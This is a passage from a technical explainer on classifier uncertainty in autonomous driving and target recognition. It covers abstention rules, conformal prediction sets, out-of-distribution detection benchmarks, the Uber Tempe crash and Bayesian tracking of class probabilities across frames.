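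The shift is "unknown" in that nobody has to describe it, but someone still has to label examples from the new conditions, and the next object has to resemble those examples. A car driving in fog for the first time has no labelled examples from fog. With 200 labelled examples instead of 2,000, coverage of the hard artificial objects was only 67%.

### Giving no label

If a set contains nearly every class, the classifier might as well abstain. The standard rule for when to do so is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow worked out for machines that read printed characters. Suppose a right label costs nothing, a wrong one costs 10 and abstaining costs 3. If the top label has a probability p of being right, giving it costs 10 × (1 − p) on average. That is no more than 3 when p is at least 0.70. In general, the classifier should give its top label when

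p ≥ 1 − (cost of abstaining / cost of a wrong label)

On the dark road, giving the label "vehicle" would have an expected loss of 4.5, so the classifier should abstain. If abstaining had a loss of 5, the threshold would be 0.50 and the classifier should give the label. Abstaining has a loss because the car must still act without a label, perhaps by slowing down unnecessarily. The rule also treats every wrong label as equally bad, so a system where some errors are worse than others must compare the expected loss of each action instead.

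Chow's rule depends on calibrated scores. In the earlier example of 1,000 labels, the 700 with the highest scores averaged 0.95, but only 85% were right. If the penalty is 10 for a wrong label and 1 for abstaining, the threshold is 0.90, so the rule labels a typical object from this group. But with 15% of these labels wrong, the average penalty for labeling is about 1.5, so the classifier should have abstained.

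A risk-coverage curve shows what abstaining achieves at every possible threshold. It plots the error rate among the labels given against the share of objects that get a label. (That share is also known as coverage, but it has nothing to do with the coverage of a prediction set.) The same 1,000 labels give three points on the curve:

| Lowest score that gets a label | Objects labelled | Wrong labels | Error rate |
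|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 231 | 23.1% |
| 0.6 | 900 | 181 | 20.1% |
| 0.8 | 700 | 105 | 15.0% |

Abstaining on 30% of objects cuts the error rate by about a third. A classifier that gave its 231 errors the lowest scores would have made no errors on the remaining 700 objects. If the scores were unrelated to the errors, the error rate would have stayed at 23.1% however many objects the classifier abstained on. The curve therefore measures how well the scores rank the objects, whether or not the scores are calibrated. Adjusting the scores without changing the order of the objects leaves the curve unchanged, though it can move the point that Chow's rule picks.

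Prediction sets can also guide abstention, for instance if the system abstains whenever a set has more than one label. However, Chau and colleagues point out that set size is a coarse measure. With four classes it can take only five values, counting the empty set. They work instead with a p-value for each class:

p-value = (1 + number of held-out scores at or above the class's own) / (n + 1)

The prediction set is the list of classes whose p-value exceeds α. Suppose two objects both get the set "vehicle" at α = 0.05, but "pedestrian" has a p-value of 0.04 for the first and 0.01 for the second. The sets are identical, although the first object came much closer to having two labels. If the system can abstain on only one of them, it should abstain on the first. In the team's experiments, measures built from all the p-values often ranked objects better than set size did. They also beat measures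 built directly from the confidence scores in some cases, depending on the task and the nonconformity score.

### Giving a broader label

Abstaining throws away whatever the classifier does know. On the dark road, it cannot tell a vehicle from a bicycle with much certainty, but it can be fairly sure that the object is not debris. Since the classes exclude one another, the score of a broader class is the sum of the scores inside it:

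| Label | Score |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.55 |
| Bicycle or pedestrian | 0.37 |
| Any road user | 0.92 |
| Any object | 1.00 |

These labels form a hierarchy. "Any road user" contains "vehicle" and "bicycle or pedestrian", and "any object" adds debris. A simple rule starts at the highest-scoring class and moves to broader groups until the score reaches a required level. If that level is 0.90, the rule skips "vehicle" and returns "any road user". The planner can then treat the object as something that may start moving and that the car must not drive over.

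The sum needs its own check, because a calibrated top score does not guarantee that the sum of three scores is calibrated. Conformal prediction can instead set the score that a group must exceed. For each held-out example, the procedure moves up the same path and records the highest score of any group that leaves out the true class, or zero if the top class is right. For the object on the dark road, the recorded score would be 0.55 if it were a pedestrian and 0.92 if it were debris. With 99 examples and a target error rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest recorded score. For each new object, the procedure moves upward until a group's score exceeds this threshold. The chosen group then contains the true class at least 95% of the time, under the same condition of exchangeability.

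A hierarchy contains only the groups that somebody has defined. If the scores were 0.50 for "vehicle" and 0.45 for "debris", a prediction set could list only those two, while the hierarchy above would have to return "any object".

Grouping labels can also shrink the large sets that separate cut-offs produce. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues grouped plant species by genus, the group-by-group method returned 10.7 labels on average at a 90% target, compared with 58.1 when each species had its own cut-off. The guarantee is weaker, because the sets can still miss a rare species too often even when its genus as a whole meets the target.

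### Can a machine act on a set?

One objection to returning several labels is that a machine has to take a single action, and a list of labels does not determine which one. In *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) call prediction sets "not directly actionable" in medical screening, where each patient needs a single decision. They convert the sets back into single labels. Their images show mouth lesions that are benign, cancerous or in between. When the top label is the in-between class and the set contains other labels, their rule picks the most probable of those others.

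With an 80% coverage target, the share of cancers labelled correctly rose from 64% to 82%, and overall accuracy from 74% to 77%. Accuracy on the in-between class fell from 85% to 80%. The collection has only 129 cancer images, so the gain on cancers is based on few test cases. On a much larger set of skin images, the share of melanomas labelled correctly rose by only about two points. The rule also needs an in-between class that can take doubtful cases, and neither "vehicle" nor "pedestrian" is such a class.

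A machine can also use the set without reducing it to one label. Ries, Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) did this with road images in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*. Their system builds a set of classes for each detected object, then adds the widest margin that any class in the set requires around the object's box. If the set contains "car" and "pedestrian" and pedestrians need the wider margin, the object gets the pedestrian's margin. Uncertainty about the class can therefore add space around the object, which a planner can use directly.

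The test used KITTI, a driving dataset, with a 1% error target for the class. APS averaged 3.46 labels per set, while RAPS averaged 1.77 and still included the true class for 99.85% of objects. In the version that adapts margins to the difficulty of each object, using class sets raised the share of boxes that fully contained the object from 72% to 76%. The boxes became looser, and their average overlap with the true box fell from 80% to 77%.

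Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) face the same trade-off in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, which describes work at Airbus on camera-based landing. They widen the box around a detected runway so that it contains the whole runway in a chosen share of cases, because later stages estimate the aircraft's position from the runway's corners. If the box is too wide, that estimate becomes less precise.

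The KITTI result is weak evidence for class sets in difficult conditions. The detector already classified more than 99% of the objects correctly, so its top label alone would have met the 1% error target. Ries and colleagues did not test class sets on their other two datasets, which have the conditions where a car would most need alternative labels. One has more unequal classes and the other differs from the detector's training data, and they expected both to produce larger sets and overly cautious boxes.

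The number of labels in a set is also a poor guide to how hard the set is to act on. A set of "car", "van" and "truck" is easier to act on than the smaller set of "debris" and "pedestrian". In air defence, "hostile aircraft" and "missile" might both justify firing, but "friendly aircraft" would not. An operator who sees "missile" and "friendly aircraft" together at least knows which question to settle before firing, if there is time.

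## Objects that fit none of the known classes

Prediction sets and broader labels both depend on the classifier's list of classes. If the list has no "horse" class, no prediction set for a horse on the road can contain the right answer. The broadest label, "any object", would still be correct, but the rule for broader labels selects it only when the narrower classes score low, so a horse that scores 0.95 for "vehicle" would be labeled a vehicle.

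Researchers call an object out-of-distribution when it is unlike the classifier's training data. Open-set recognition is the task of labelling objects from the known classes while rejecting everything else.

### Why the scores cannot reveal a missing class

Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. Adding the same number to every raw score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 for vehicle, bicycle and pedestrian give "vehicle" a confidence score of 0.84. Raw scores of 0, −2 and −3 give the same result, even though these scores may reflect far less evidence for all three classes. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) explains that the confidence score measures which known class fits best, and that this class may still fit poorly.

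Conformal prediction has the same problem. With four classes, the top confidence score is always at least 0.25, so the earlier cut-off, which admits any class scoring at least 0.10, never produces an empty set. A stricter cut-off can produce one, but only when the scores are spread out. The coverage guarantee does not help either, because a horse is not exchangeable with held-out examples that include no horses.

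*Physically Consistent Risk Calibration for Open-World Alarm Filtering* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a classifier on known and unfamiliar events in simulations of a fibre-optic cable that senses intruders through vibration. The classifier was 99.9% accurate on known events and well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.024. On unfamiliar events its average confidence was still 0.845, and it raised an alarm for 42% to 64% of the harmless ones. A conformal threshold fitted to known harmless events did not fix this.

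### Top score and energy

The simplest test for unfamiliar objects, which *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) set out as a baseline, flags an object when its top confidence score is low:

u = 1 − max(p₁, …, pₙ)

The test flags objects with high uncertainty u, such as the object on the dark road (u = 0.45), and passes those with low u, such as the car in daylight (u = 0.03). But it also passes a horse labelled "vehicle, 0.95", which has u = 0.05, and flags distant cars that belong to a known class but are hard to see. An ensemble can sometimes distinguish objects outside the known classes from known objects that are hard to see, unless all its members make the same mistake.

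The energy test uses the overall level of the raw scores, which softmax discards:

E = −ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Higher energy suggests an unfamiliar object. An object with raw scores of 4, 2 and 1 has an energy of −4.17, while one with scores of 0, −2 and −3 has an energy of −0.17. A threshold of −2 would flag only the second, although softmax gives both the same class probabilities.

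One high raw score is enough to make the energy low, so the test misses unfamiliar objects that strongly resemble a known class. Ordinary training also doesn't directly keep the overall level of the raw scores informative, because the usual penalty, −ln p, stays the same if every raw score rises or falls by the same amount.

### Distance from the training data

Before it computes raw scores, a network turns each object into a list of numbers called features. Objects that the network treats as similar have similar features, so a large distance from every training example suggests something new. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance from a class:

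d = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

Here f is the object's features, μ is the average for the class, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. Suppose training vehicles average 10 on one feature and 5 on another, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and the features vary independently. A new object with values of 12 and 7 is one standard deviation from the average on the first feature and four on the second, so its distance is √(1² + 4²) ≈ 4.1.

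*Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) identifies drones by their radio signals. It sets each class's cut-off at the average distance of its members plus three standard deviations. For two normally distributed features, the cut-off is about 1.25 + 3 × 0.66 = 3.2, so the object above would count as unknown. Another version measures the distance to the nearest training examples, which suits a class whose members form several clusters.

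Distance tests can only use the features a network has learned. If the network learned to separate its classes without detecting legs, it may place a horse among the vehicles. It may also place a familiar kind of car far from the training cars because of fog.

Whether the distance test or the energy test works better depends heavily on the unfamiliar objects. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) compared the two on a classifier of small photographs, with thresholds that accepted 95% of images from known classes. On one collection of unfamiliar images, the distance test wrongly accepted 15% and the energy test 53%. On Places365, a collection of scenes, the distance test wrongly accepted 69% and the energy test 40%.

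Objects that closely resemble a known class remain difficult. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on 50 types of aircraft, using features from DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, and showed it 50 other types. They then took the unknown aircraft with a top confidence score of at least 0.9 and counted how many each test still accepted:

| Test | Known aircraft rejected | High-confidence unknown aircraft accepted |
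|---|---|---|
| Top score | 47.5% | 86.9% |
| Energy | 22.1% | 98.2% |
| ViM | 83.7% | 2.9% |
| EGUR-A | 69.8% | 7.1% |

ViM relies on how far an object's features lie from the space that the training features occupy. EGUR-A, the team's own method, also checks whether the object is close enough to training examples of its proposed class and closer to them than to other classes. The tests use different thresholds, so the table does not rank them, but it shows that the two tests that caught most of the unknown aircraft also rejected most of the known ones.

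When the team matched the rejection rates, distance from the training space alone worked as well as EGUR-A on aircraft. But for birds, the class-specific checks cut the share of high-confidence unknowns that were accepted from 34% to 20%.

A better network does not stop the system from accepting unknown objects. With the top-score test, replacing an older network with DINOv2 raised the share of known aircraft that the system accepted and labelled correctly from 10% to 50%, but it also raised the share of high-confidence unknowns that the system accepted from 48% to 87%.

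### Results on road obstacles

Road benchmarks usually ask a system to mark the pixels that belong to unexpected objects. When the threshold is set so that the system marks 95% of these pixels, the standard measure, FPR95, is the share of ordinary pixels it marks by mistake. Image-classification papers often use the same name for nearly the reverse. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines it as the share of unfamiliar images that the system accepts as known when it accepts 95% of the known ones.

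The table gives false-alarm rates at 95% detection for four camera-based methods. Most of the rates come from *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026), but the rate for OoDDINO on Lost & Found comes from *OoDDINO* (2025).

| Method | SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes Lost & Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARAD | 2.51% | 0.07% | 3.96% | 11.58% |
| UNO | 1.98% | 0.20% | 7.40% | 2.70% |
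| OoDDINO | 7.70% | 0.05% | 4.78% | 0.06% |
| PixOOD | 54.33% | 0.30% | 4.30% | 0.54% |

On Lost & Found, the best recent methods do much better than the plain top-score test, which has a false-alarm rate of 10.4%, and a Mahalanobis test, which has a rate of 11.2%. But none is reliably good on all four test sets. PixOOD does very well on Lost & Found but wrongly marks more than half of the ordinary pixels in the SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly images.

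Mu and colleagues wanted LARAD to detect familiar objects in the wrong place, such as a rubbish bin in a traffic lane, so they trained it on more than 6,000 street images in which they had moved background objects onto the road. They plausibly attribute its weak result on Lost & Found to its reliance on layout, which helps less with very small, isolated obstacles.

Small percentages can still mean many false alarms. In an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, 0.07% is about 700 pixels and 2.51% is about 26,000, enough to fill a square 160 pixels wide. The 95% is also a share of pixels, and large objects contribute most of them, so a system can reach 95% while missing many small objects entirely.

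In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) used lidar to record objects such as buckets, chairs and surfboards on real roads. Most were less than a metre high and returned fewer than 50 laser points on average. The benchmark leaves out objects more than 50 metres away, although a car at motorway speed needs a greater distance to stop.

*Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 3.3% at 95% detection on this test set, compared with 58% for an ensemble and 81% for a test based on the largest raw score. The method uses a variant of the energy test that corrects for class imbalance, and it creates training examples by raising random patches of road surface in recorded scans.

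Those percentages are shares of laser points. When Li and colleagues grouped the flagged points into objects, their method recovered only 26% of the hazards. The test based on the largest raw score recovered the same share but reported far more false objects. The published scores imply that about 40% of the objects their method reported were real, compared with about 1% for the simpler test.

### Unfamiliar vehicles in radar and infrared images

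Military target recognition has the same problem and fewer examples. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks to recognise 40 types of civilian vehicle in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which combine many radar echoes into a picture of the ground. In each run, ten types had training images from only one viewing angle, while the other thirty also had images from the angle used in the test.

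| Gap between the angles | Correct labels for the ten types | Images of the ten types labelled as one of the thirty |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 30° | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 45° | 9.0% | 89.5% |

At the 45° gap, accuracy on a type was higher, at 22.4%, when no type had training images from the test angle. Shaya suggests that the network uses the look of the angle as evidence for the thirty types with training images from that angle. All forty types were on the list, so this is a milder case than a vehicle type with no training images at all. Shaya reports only labels, so it is unclear how many of these errors a top-score or distance test would have caught. The viewing angle is usually known, however, and Shaya proposes sending an image to an analyst when the nearest reference image is from a very different angle.

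The background may also mislead a test for unfamiliar objects. With the vehicle blanked out, Shaya's network still identified the right type 63% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. If the network's features describe the ground as much as the vehicle, the test could fail to flag a new vehicle on familiar ground.

False-alarm rates at a fixed detection rate are harder to find here than for roads. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) argues that this measure suits methods with a single threshold and may not allow a fair comparison with its own method, which sets a threshold for each class.

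Cuellar, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Classification of Objects with Unknown Rejection (SCOUR) Using Infra-Red Sensor Imagery*, report the probability that a known vehicle gets a higher familiarity score than an unknown one. In infrared images of military and civilian vehicles, this probability ranged from 0.79 to 0.90 with their main network, depending on which vehicle types they held out of training. At 0.79, the unknown vehicle scores higher in about a fifth of pairs. In one of these tests, a different network raised accuracy on known vehicles from 82.9% to 83.8% but lowered the probability from 0.90 to 0.82.

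### Detecting an obstacle without naming it

A car can avoid an object without classifying it, provided it detects the space the object fills. A lidar system can estimate the road surface, remove the points that lie on it and group the remaining points into clusters. It then treats each cluster as an obstacle with a position and a size. Radar can measure an object's distance and its speed along the line of sight without classifying it, but it locates objects less precisely than lidar and picks up echoes from harmless things such as drain covers.

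Another approach divides the surroundings into small cells and estimates whether each is occupied. Bayes' rule updates each estimate one measurement at a time. Suppose a laser return from a cell is four times as likely if the cell is occupied as if it is empty. If the odds start even, one return makes them 4 to 1, and a second independent return makes them 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. A beam that passes straight through the cell lowers the odds. An occupancy network is a neural network that estimates which cells are filled, often from camera images. It doesn't need to classify the object, but it learned from examples and can still fail on unusual shapes.

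These methods can also miss objects. Nekrasov and colleagues note that ground removal is sensitive to its settings and misses many smaller objects. Thin objects can fall between laser beams. Beams 0.2 degrees apart are about 7 centimetres apart at 20 metres, which leaves room for a chain to hang between them. Li and colleagues show an armchair on the road that a conventional network labelled "road". A system that used such labels to remove the ground would also remove the armchair.

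Waymo's robotaxis have hit chains, gates and similar barriers, which a car should avoid whatever class they belong to. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA as recall 25E-034, describes these collisions. NHTSA had cited seven between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more between February and December 2024. None caused an injury. The recall covered the software in 1,212 vehicles.

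Waymo attributes the collisions either to how its driving system detected the barrier or to how the system responded after detecting it. The form's separate field for the cause is marked "NR", for "not reported", and NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025) adds no further explanation. Because the cars may have detected some barriers and responded wrongly, the recall is not clear evidence of a failure to recognise unfamiliar objects. Waymo was already changing its software when NHTSA began its investigation in May 2024. It released the remedy that November, had updated every car by December 26, and says the new version significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions.

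### Position without a class

When a system detects a stationary object but cannot classify it, the planner has little basis for predicting what the object will do. A metre-tall box at the edge of the road will probably be in the same place two seconds later, but a child of the same height running at 3 metres per second could be 6 metres away, on the far side of the lane. A car that treats every unclassified stationary object as fixed may drive into the child's path, while allowing for 6 metres of movement will make it brake for every box on the verge.

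If the object is already moving, the car can assume that the object will keep its current speed and direction. This works for a second or so but cannot predict that a cyclist will follow a bend or that a pedestrian will turn onto a crosswalk. Methods such as PriorMotion learn to predict motion without classes, though they have less information about an object that has not moved yet. The software in Uber's 2018 test car put objects it could not identify in a class called "other" and gave them no goal from which to predict a path.

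## Carrying class hypotheses through time

A system can learn where an object is heading without a reliable class by comparing the object's successive positions, but only if it treats those positions as belonging to one object. Uber's test car stopped linking the positions each time the object's label changed.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road lit by streetlights, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The account below follows its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

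The system predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. If an object's class changed, the system stopped using its earlier positions. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, so the system assumed they would stay where they were and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

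| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
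| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Until the last second and a half, the system predicted that the object would either stand still or travel parallel to the car, and neither path led to a collision. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, the woman would have moved about 2.4 metres between the first detection and the 3.9-second mark, enough to show that something was crossing the road, whatever its class.

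At 1.5 seconds the system planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the system recognised an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the delay began.

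After the delay, the system would brake as hard as its limit allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking could not prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

A car travelling at 44 mph and keeping within both of Uber's limits needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in roughly 2.1 seconds at that speed. That long before the impact, the system was predicting a bicycle in the next lane. But police found that this car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it in about 21 metres. It had roughly that distance left when the suppression began, so immediate full braking would at least have made the impact much slower.

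NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. The phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for five of the last six seconds before the collision. The contributing factors NTSB listed included Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks. Uber's system switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

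### Pedestrians away from crosswalks

According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Uber's system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. The NTSB's account is more complicated, although one sentence in its final report says that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The report also says that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

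Elsewhere, though, NTSB writes that the system could detect and identify pedestrians but "would not assign them an inherent goal of jaywalking". A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal, but the system might still predict a crossing from the person's observed velocity if it kept detecting and classifying them as a pedestrian. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, describes the same condition.

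On this fuller description, the crosswalk rule affected the predicted path and not the choice of class. The fallback required a stable "pedestrian" label, which the woman never received. (Smart Cities Dive lists "pedestrian" among the labels the system gave her, but NTSB's table contains no such entry.)

### The repair

Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, at no more than 25 mph. Its software now kept an object's earlier positions when the object's class changed, and it included crossing away from a crosswalk among the object's possible goals. Uber also removed the braking delay and allowed emergency braking even when it could only soften an impact.

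At the NTSB's request, Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018. This version detected the woman and classified her correctly from about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross the car's path, began braking more than 4 seconds before the time of the original impact and avoided the collision.

Uber ran this simulation itself, and the new software included other changes. It also classified the object correctly, so the result doesn't show whether keeping the position history would have been enough if the label had kept switching.

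### Updating class probabilities

A track can carry class probabilities forward as well as positions. Bayes' rule does this recursively, using the result of each observation as the starting point for the next:

Pₜ(c) = Pₜ₋₁(c) × P(Eₜ | c) / Σⱼ [Pₜ₋₁(j) × P(Eₜ | j)]

Here Pₜ(c) is the probability of class c after observation Eₜ, and the sum runs over all the classes. Suppose the object on the dark road next shows a narrow outline, and then a movement like swinging legs:

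| Class | Start | Chance of narrow outline | After outline | Chance of leg-like movement | After movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Bicycle | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Pedestrian | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Harmless debris | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

"Pedestrian" rises from third place to first in two observations. The top label changes twice during that time, but all the observations stay in one object's record, and the planner can detect that the pedestrian hypothesis is becoming more likely before it ranks first.

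The formula uses the probability of the observation under each class, but a classifier usually outputs the probability of each class given the observation. Multiplying the scores from successive frames (single camera images or laser scans) therefore counts the base rates again with every frame. Suppose vehicles made up 70% of the training objects and pedestrians 5%, and two independent frames both give the dark-road scores of 0.55 for vehicle and 0.12 for pedestrian. Multiplying the scores gives odds of 21 to 1 for a vehicle. This counts the 14 to 1 base-rate odds twice, and dividing them out once reduces the odds to 1.5 to 1.

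Even the uncorrected product can help. Muthivhi, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference*, studied "label flickering" in wildlife recordings, where the label of one animal jumps between species from frame to frame. They took bursts of four frames, one second apart, linked the detections of each animal with a tracker, and multiplied the classifier's scores along each track. The table gives the share of correct labels with one of their simpler trackers:

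| Recordings | Each frame alone | Majority vote along the track | Multiplied scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnimalTrack | 45.2% | 48.8% | 51.4% |
| MammAlps | 77.2% | 79.4% | 81.9% |
| SA-FARI | 22.3% | 23.2% | 23.5% |

Multiplying the scores beat a majority vote on all three collections, which suggests that the lower-ranked scores carried useful information. The gain was smallest on SA-FARI, where the classifier was usually wrong. Combining frames removes errors that appear in only some of them, but when the classifier makes the same mistake in every frame, it increases confidence in the wrong class.

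Road trackers have the same trouble with changing labels. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes a roadside system whose labels change as its estimate of an object's size grows. The system classified 47 of 48 tracks correctly. The exception was a cyclist riding straight towards the sensor, whose narrow outline resembled a pedestrian's. A track counted as correct if the right label held for most of its duration, so a correct track can still include wrong labels in the first second, when the right label may matter most to a car. The paper suggests adding a memory of each object's earlier classes.

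Flickering can also break the track if the tracker discards detections whose confidence dips for a frame. *COVTrack++* (2026) addresses this by carrying confidence from one frame to the next, which gives the tracker better candidates to link when an object moves fast or is partly hidden.

### Why a class at zero never returns

The update multiplies each class's old probability by a number based on the new evidence, so a class with zero probability stays at zero however strong that evidence is. A class can be set to zero by accident, for instance if a sender omits "pedestrian" because of its low score and the receiver assigns missing classes zero probability. Even a perfectly clear view of a person one second later then cannot raise the probability of "pedestrian" above zero.

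A probability floor prevents this. After each update, the tracker raises any class below, say, 0.01 to that value and rescales the rest. Suppose only "vehicle" and "pedestrian" remain, "pedestrian" is at the floor, and each new frame favours a pedestrian 4 to 1. After four frames, the odds of a pedestrian rise from 1/99 to 256/99, or about 2.6 to 1. With a floor of one in a million, the two classes would become about equally likely only after ten such frames. At ten frames per second, the six extra frames take 0.6 seconds, or about 12 metres of travel at the Uber car's speed.

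A higher probability floor speeds recovery from a wrong classification but leaves more probability on unlikely classes. With ten classes and a floor of 0.01, the most likely class can have a probability of at most 0.91, and a planner that reacts to every 1% chance of a pedestrian would brake constantly.

A class-transition matrix does the same job with more detail. It holds the probability T(j → c) that an object of class j at the last observation belongs to class c at this one. The tracker applies it before each update:

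P⁻ₜ(c) = Σⱼ [Pₜ₋₁(j) × T(j → c)]

The result, P⁻ₜ(c), replaces Pₜ₋₁(c) in the update. Some transitions are real, as when a cyclist dismounts and walks. A car can't become a pedestrian, but a small probability for that transition allows for the tracker mistakenly attaching a pedestrian's detections to a car's track. Tracking software already uses transition matrices for changes of motion. *Stone Soup* (2025), for example, simulates aircraft that switch between three motion models with set probabilities.

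Suppose the matrix gives a 1% chance of switching between "vehicle" and "pedestrian", in either direction, at each frame. A pedestrian probability of zero then becomes 0.01 before the classifier processes the next frame. The matrix also stops evidence from accumulating without limit. If every frame favours a vehicle 2 to 1, the pedestrian probability settles at about 1%. Without the matrix, 30 such frames would cut the odds of a pedestrian by a factor of about a billion. The 1% has to suit the frame rate, though, because at ten frames per second it amounts to nearly a 10% chance of switching each second.

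### Counting similar frames as independent

A factor of a billion is suspiciously large for three seconds of weak evidence. The recursive update assumes that observations are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true class is known, one frame doesn't help predict the next. Successive frames rarely satisfy this. If glare hides a person's legs in one frame, it will probably hide them a tenth of a second later.

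On the dark road, the pedestrian-to-vehicle odds start at 0.12 / 0.55 = 0.22. Suppose five frames each favour a vehicle 2 to 1:

| How the tracker counts the frames | Combined likelihood ratio for a vehicle | Pedestrian-to-vehicle odds |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent pieces of evidence | 2⁵ = 32 | 0.007 |
| One piece of evidence seen five times | 2 | 0.11 |

After half a second, the tracker's confidence is wrong by a factor of 16, even if every frame's score was perfectly calibrated. The truth usually lies between the two rows.

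Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, built this into the update for a robot that looks for doors and signs. A robot standing still in front of an unchanging scene should learn almost nothing after a handful of images. In the simpler of their two models, the value of a new observation E grows with the distance the robot has moved:

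new probability = old probability × [α × P(E | class) / P(E) + (1 − α)]

The weight α rises in proportion to the distance the robot has moved since its nearest earlier observation, from 0 at no movement to 1 at 3 metres. An α of 0 leaves the probability unchanged, and an α of 1 gives the ordinary update. For a frame that favours a vehicle 2 to 1, the dark-road odds would stay at 0.22 with no movement, but fall to 0.16 after 1.5 metres or 0.11 after 3 metres.

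Velez and colleagues' second model learns the correlations between observations from data. In simulations with two signs and two misleading objects, 93% of the objects that the robot accepted as signs were real, and it found 72% of the signs. With a rival planner that assumed independent observations, these figures were 54% and 43%. Velez and colleagues attribute the rival's poor result to overconfidence, since it took several looks from nearly the same place and gave them too much weight. But the planners also searched for routes in different ways, and there were only 20 trials. In a larger simulation with doors, the team's simpler model found more of the real doors than the rival (76% against 66%) but also accepted more false ones.

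In *Efficient and accurate object detection with simultaneous classification and tracking*, Li and Guivant (2020) classify objects whose class is uncertain by combining only frames that show substantially different views. Distance travelled would be a poor measure of that difference for a car, because at 20 metres per second it moves 2 metres between frames while its viewing angle to an object straight ahead stays almost the same. When the class seems clear, the tracker copies the label forward without classifying the object again, because classification takes about 260 milliseconds per laser scan on an ordinary processor and finding the objects takes only 31. This stops labels from flickering, but it also preserves a wrong label that began with a high score.

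When one network processes views from different angles, its predictions can share an error. *Fusion framework and multimodality for the Laplacian approximation of Bayesian neural networks* (2023) accounts for this by treating one network's predictions over a sequence as correlated. In one example, a lynx walks past a camera and the network labels the last image "wolf", but the combined result remains "lynx".

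A cruder correction raises each frame's likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.2, the five frames in the table count as one. Engineers can choose the power by checking the combined probabilities against recorded tracks whose true classes they know. This calibrates the probabilities for whole tracks instead of single frames.

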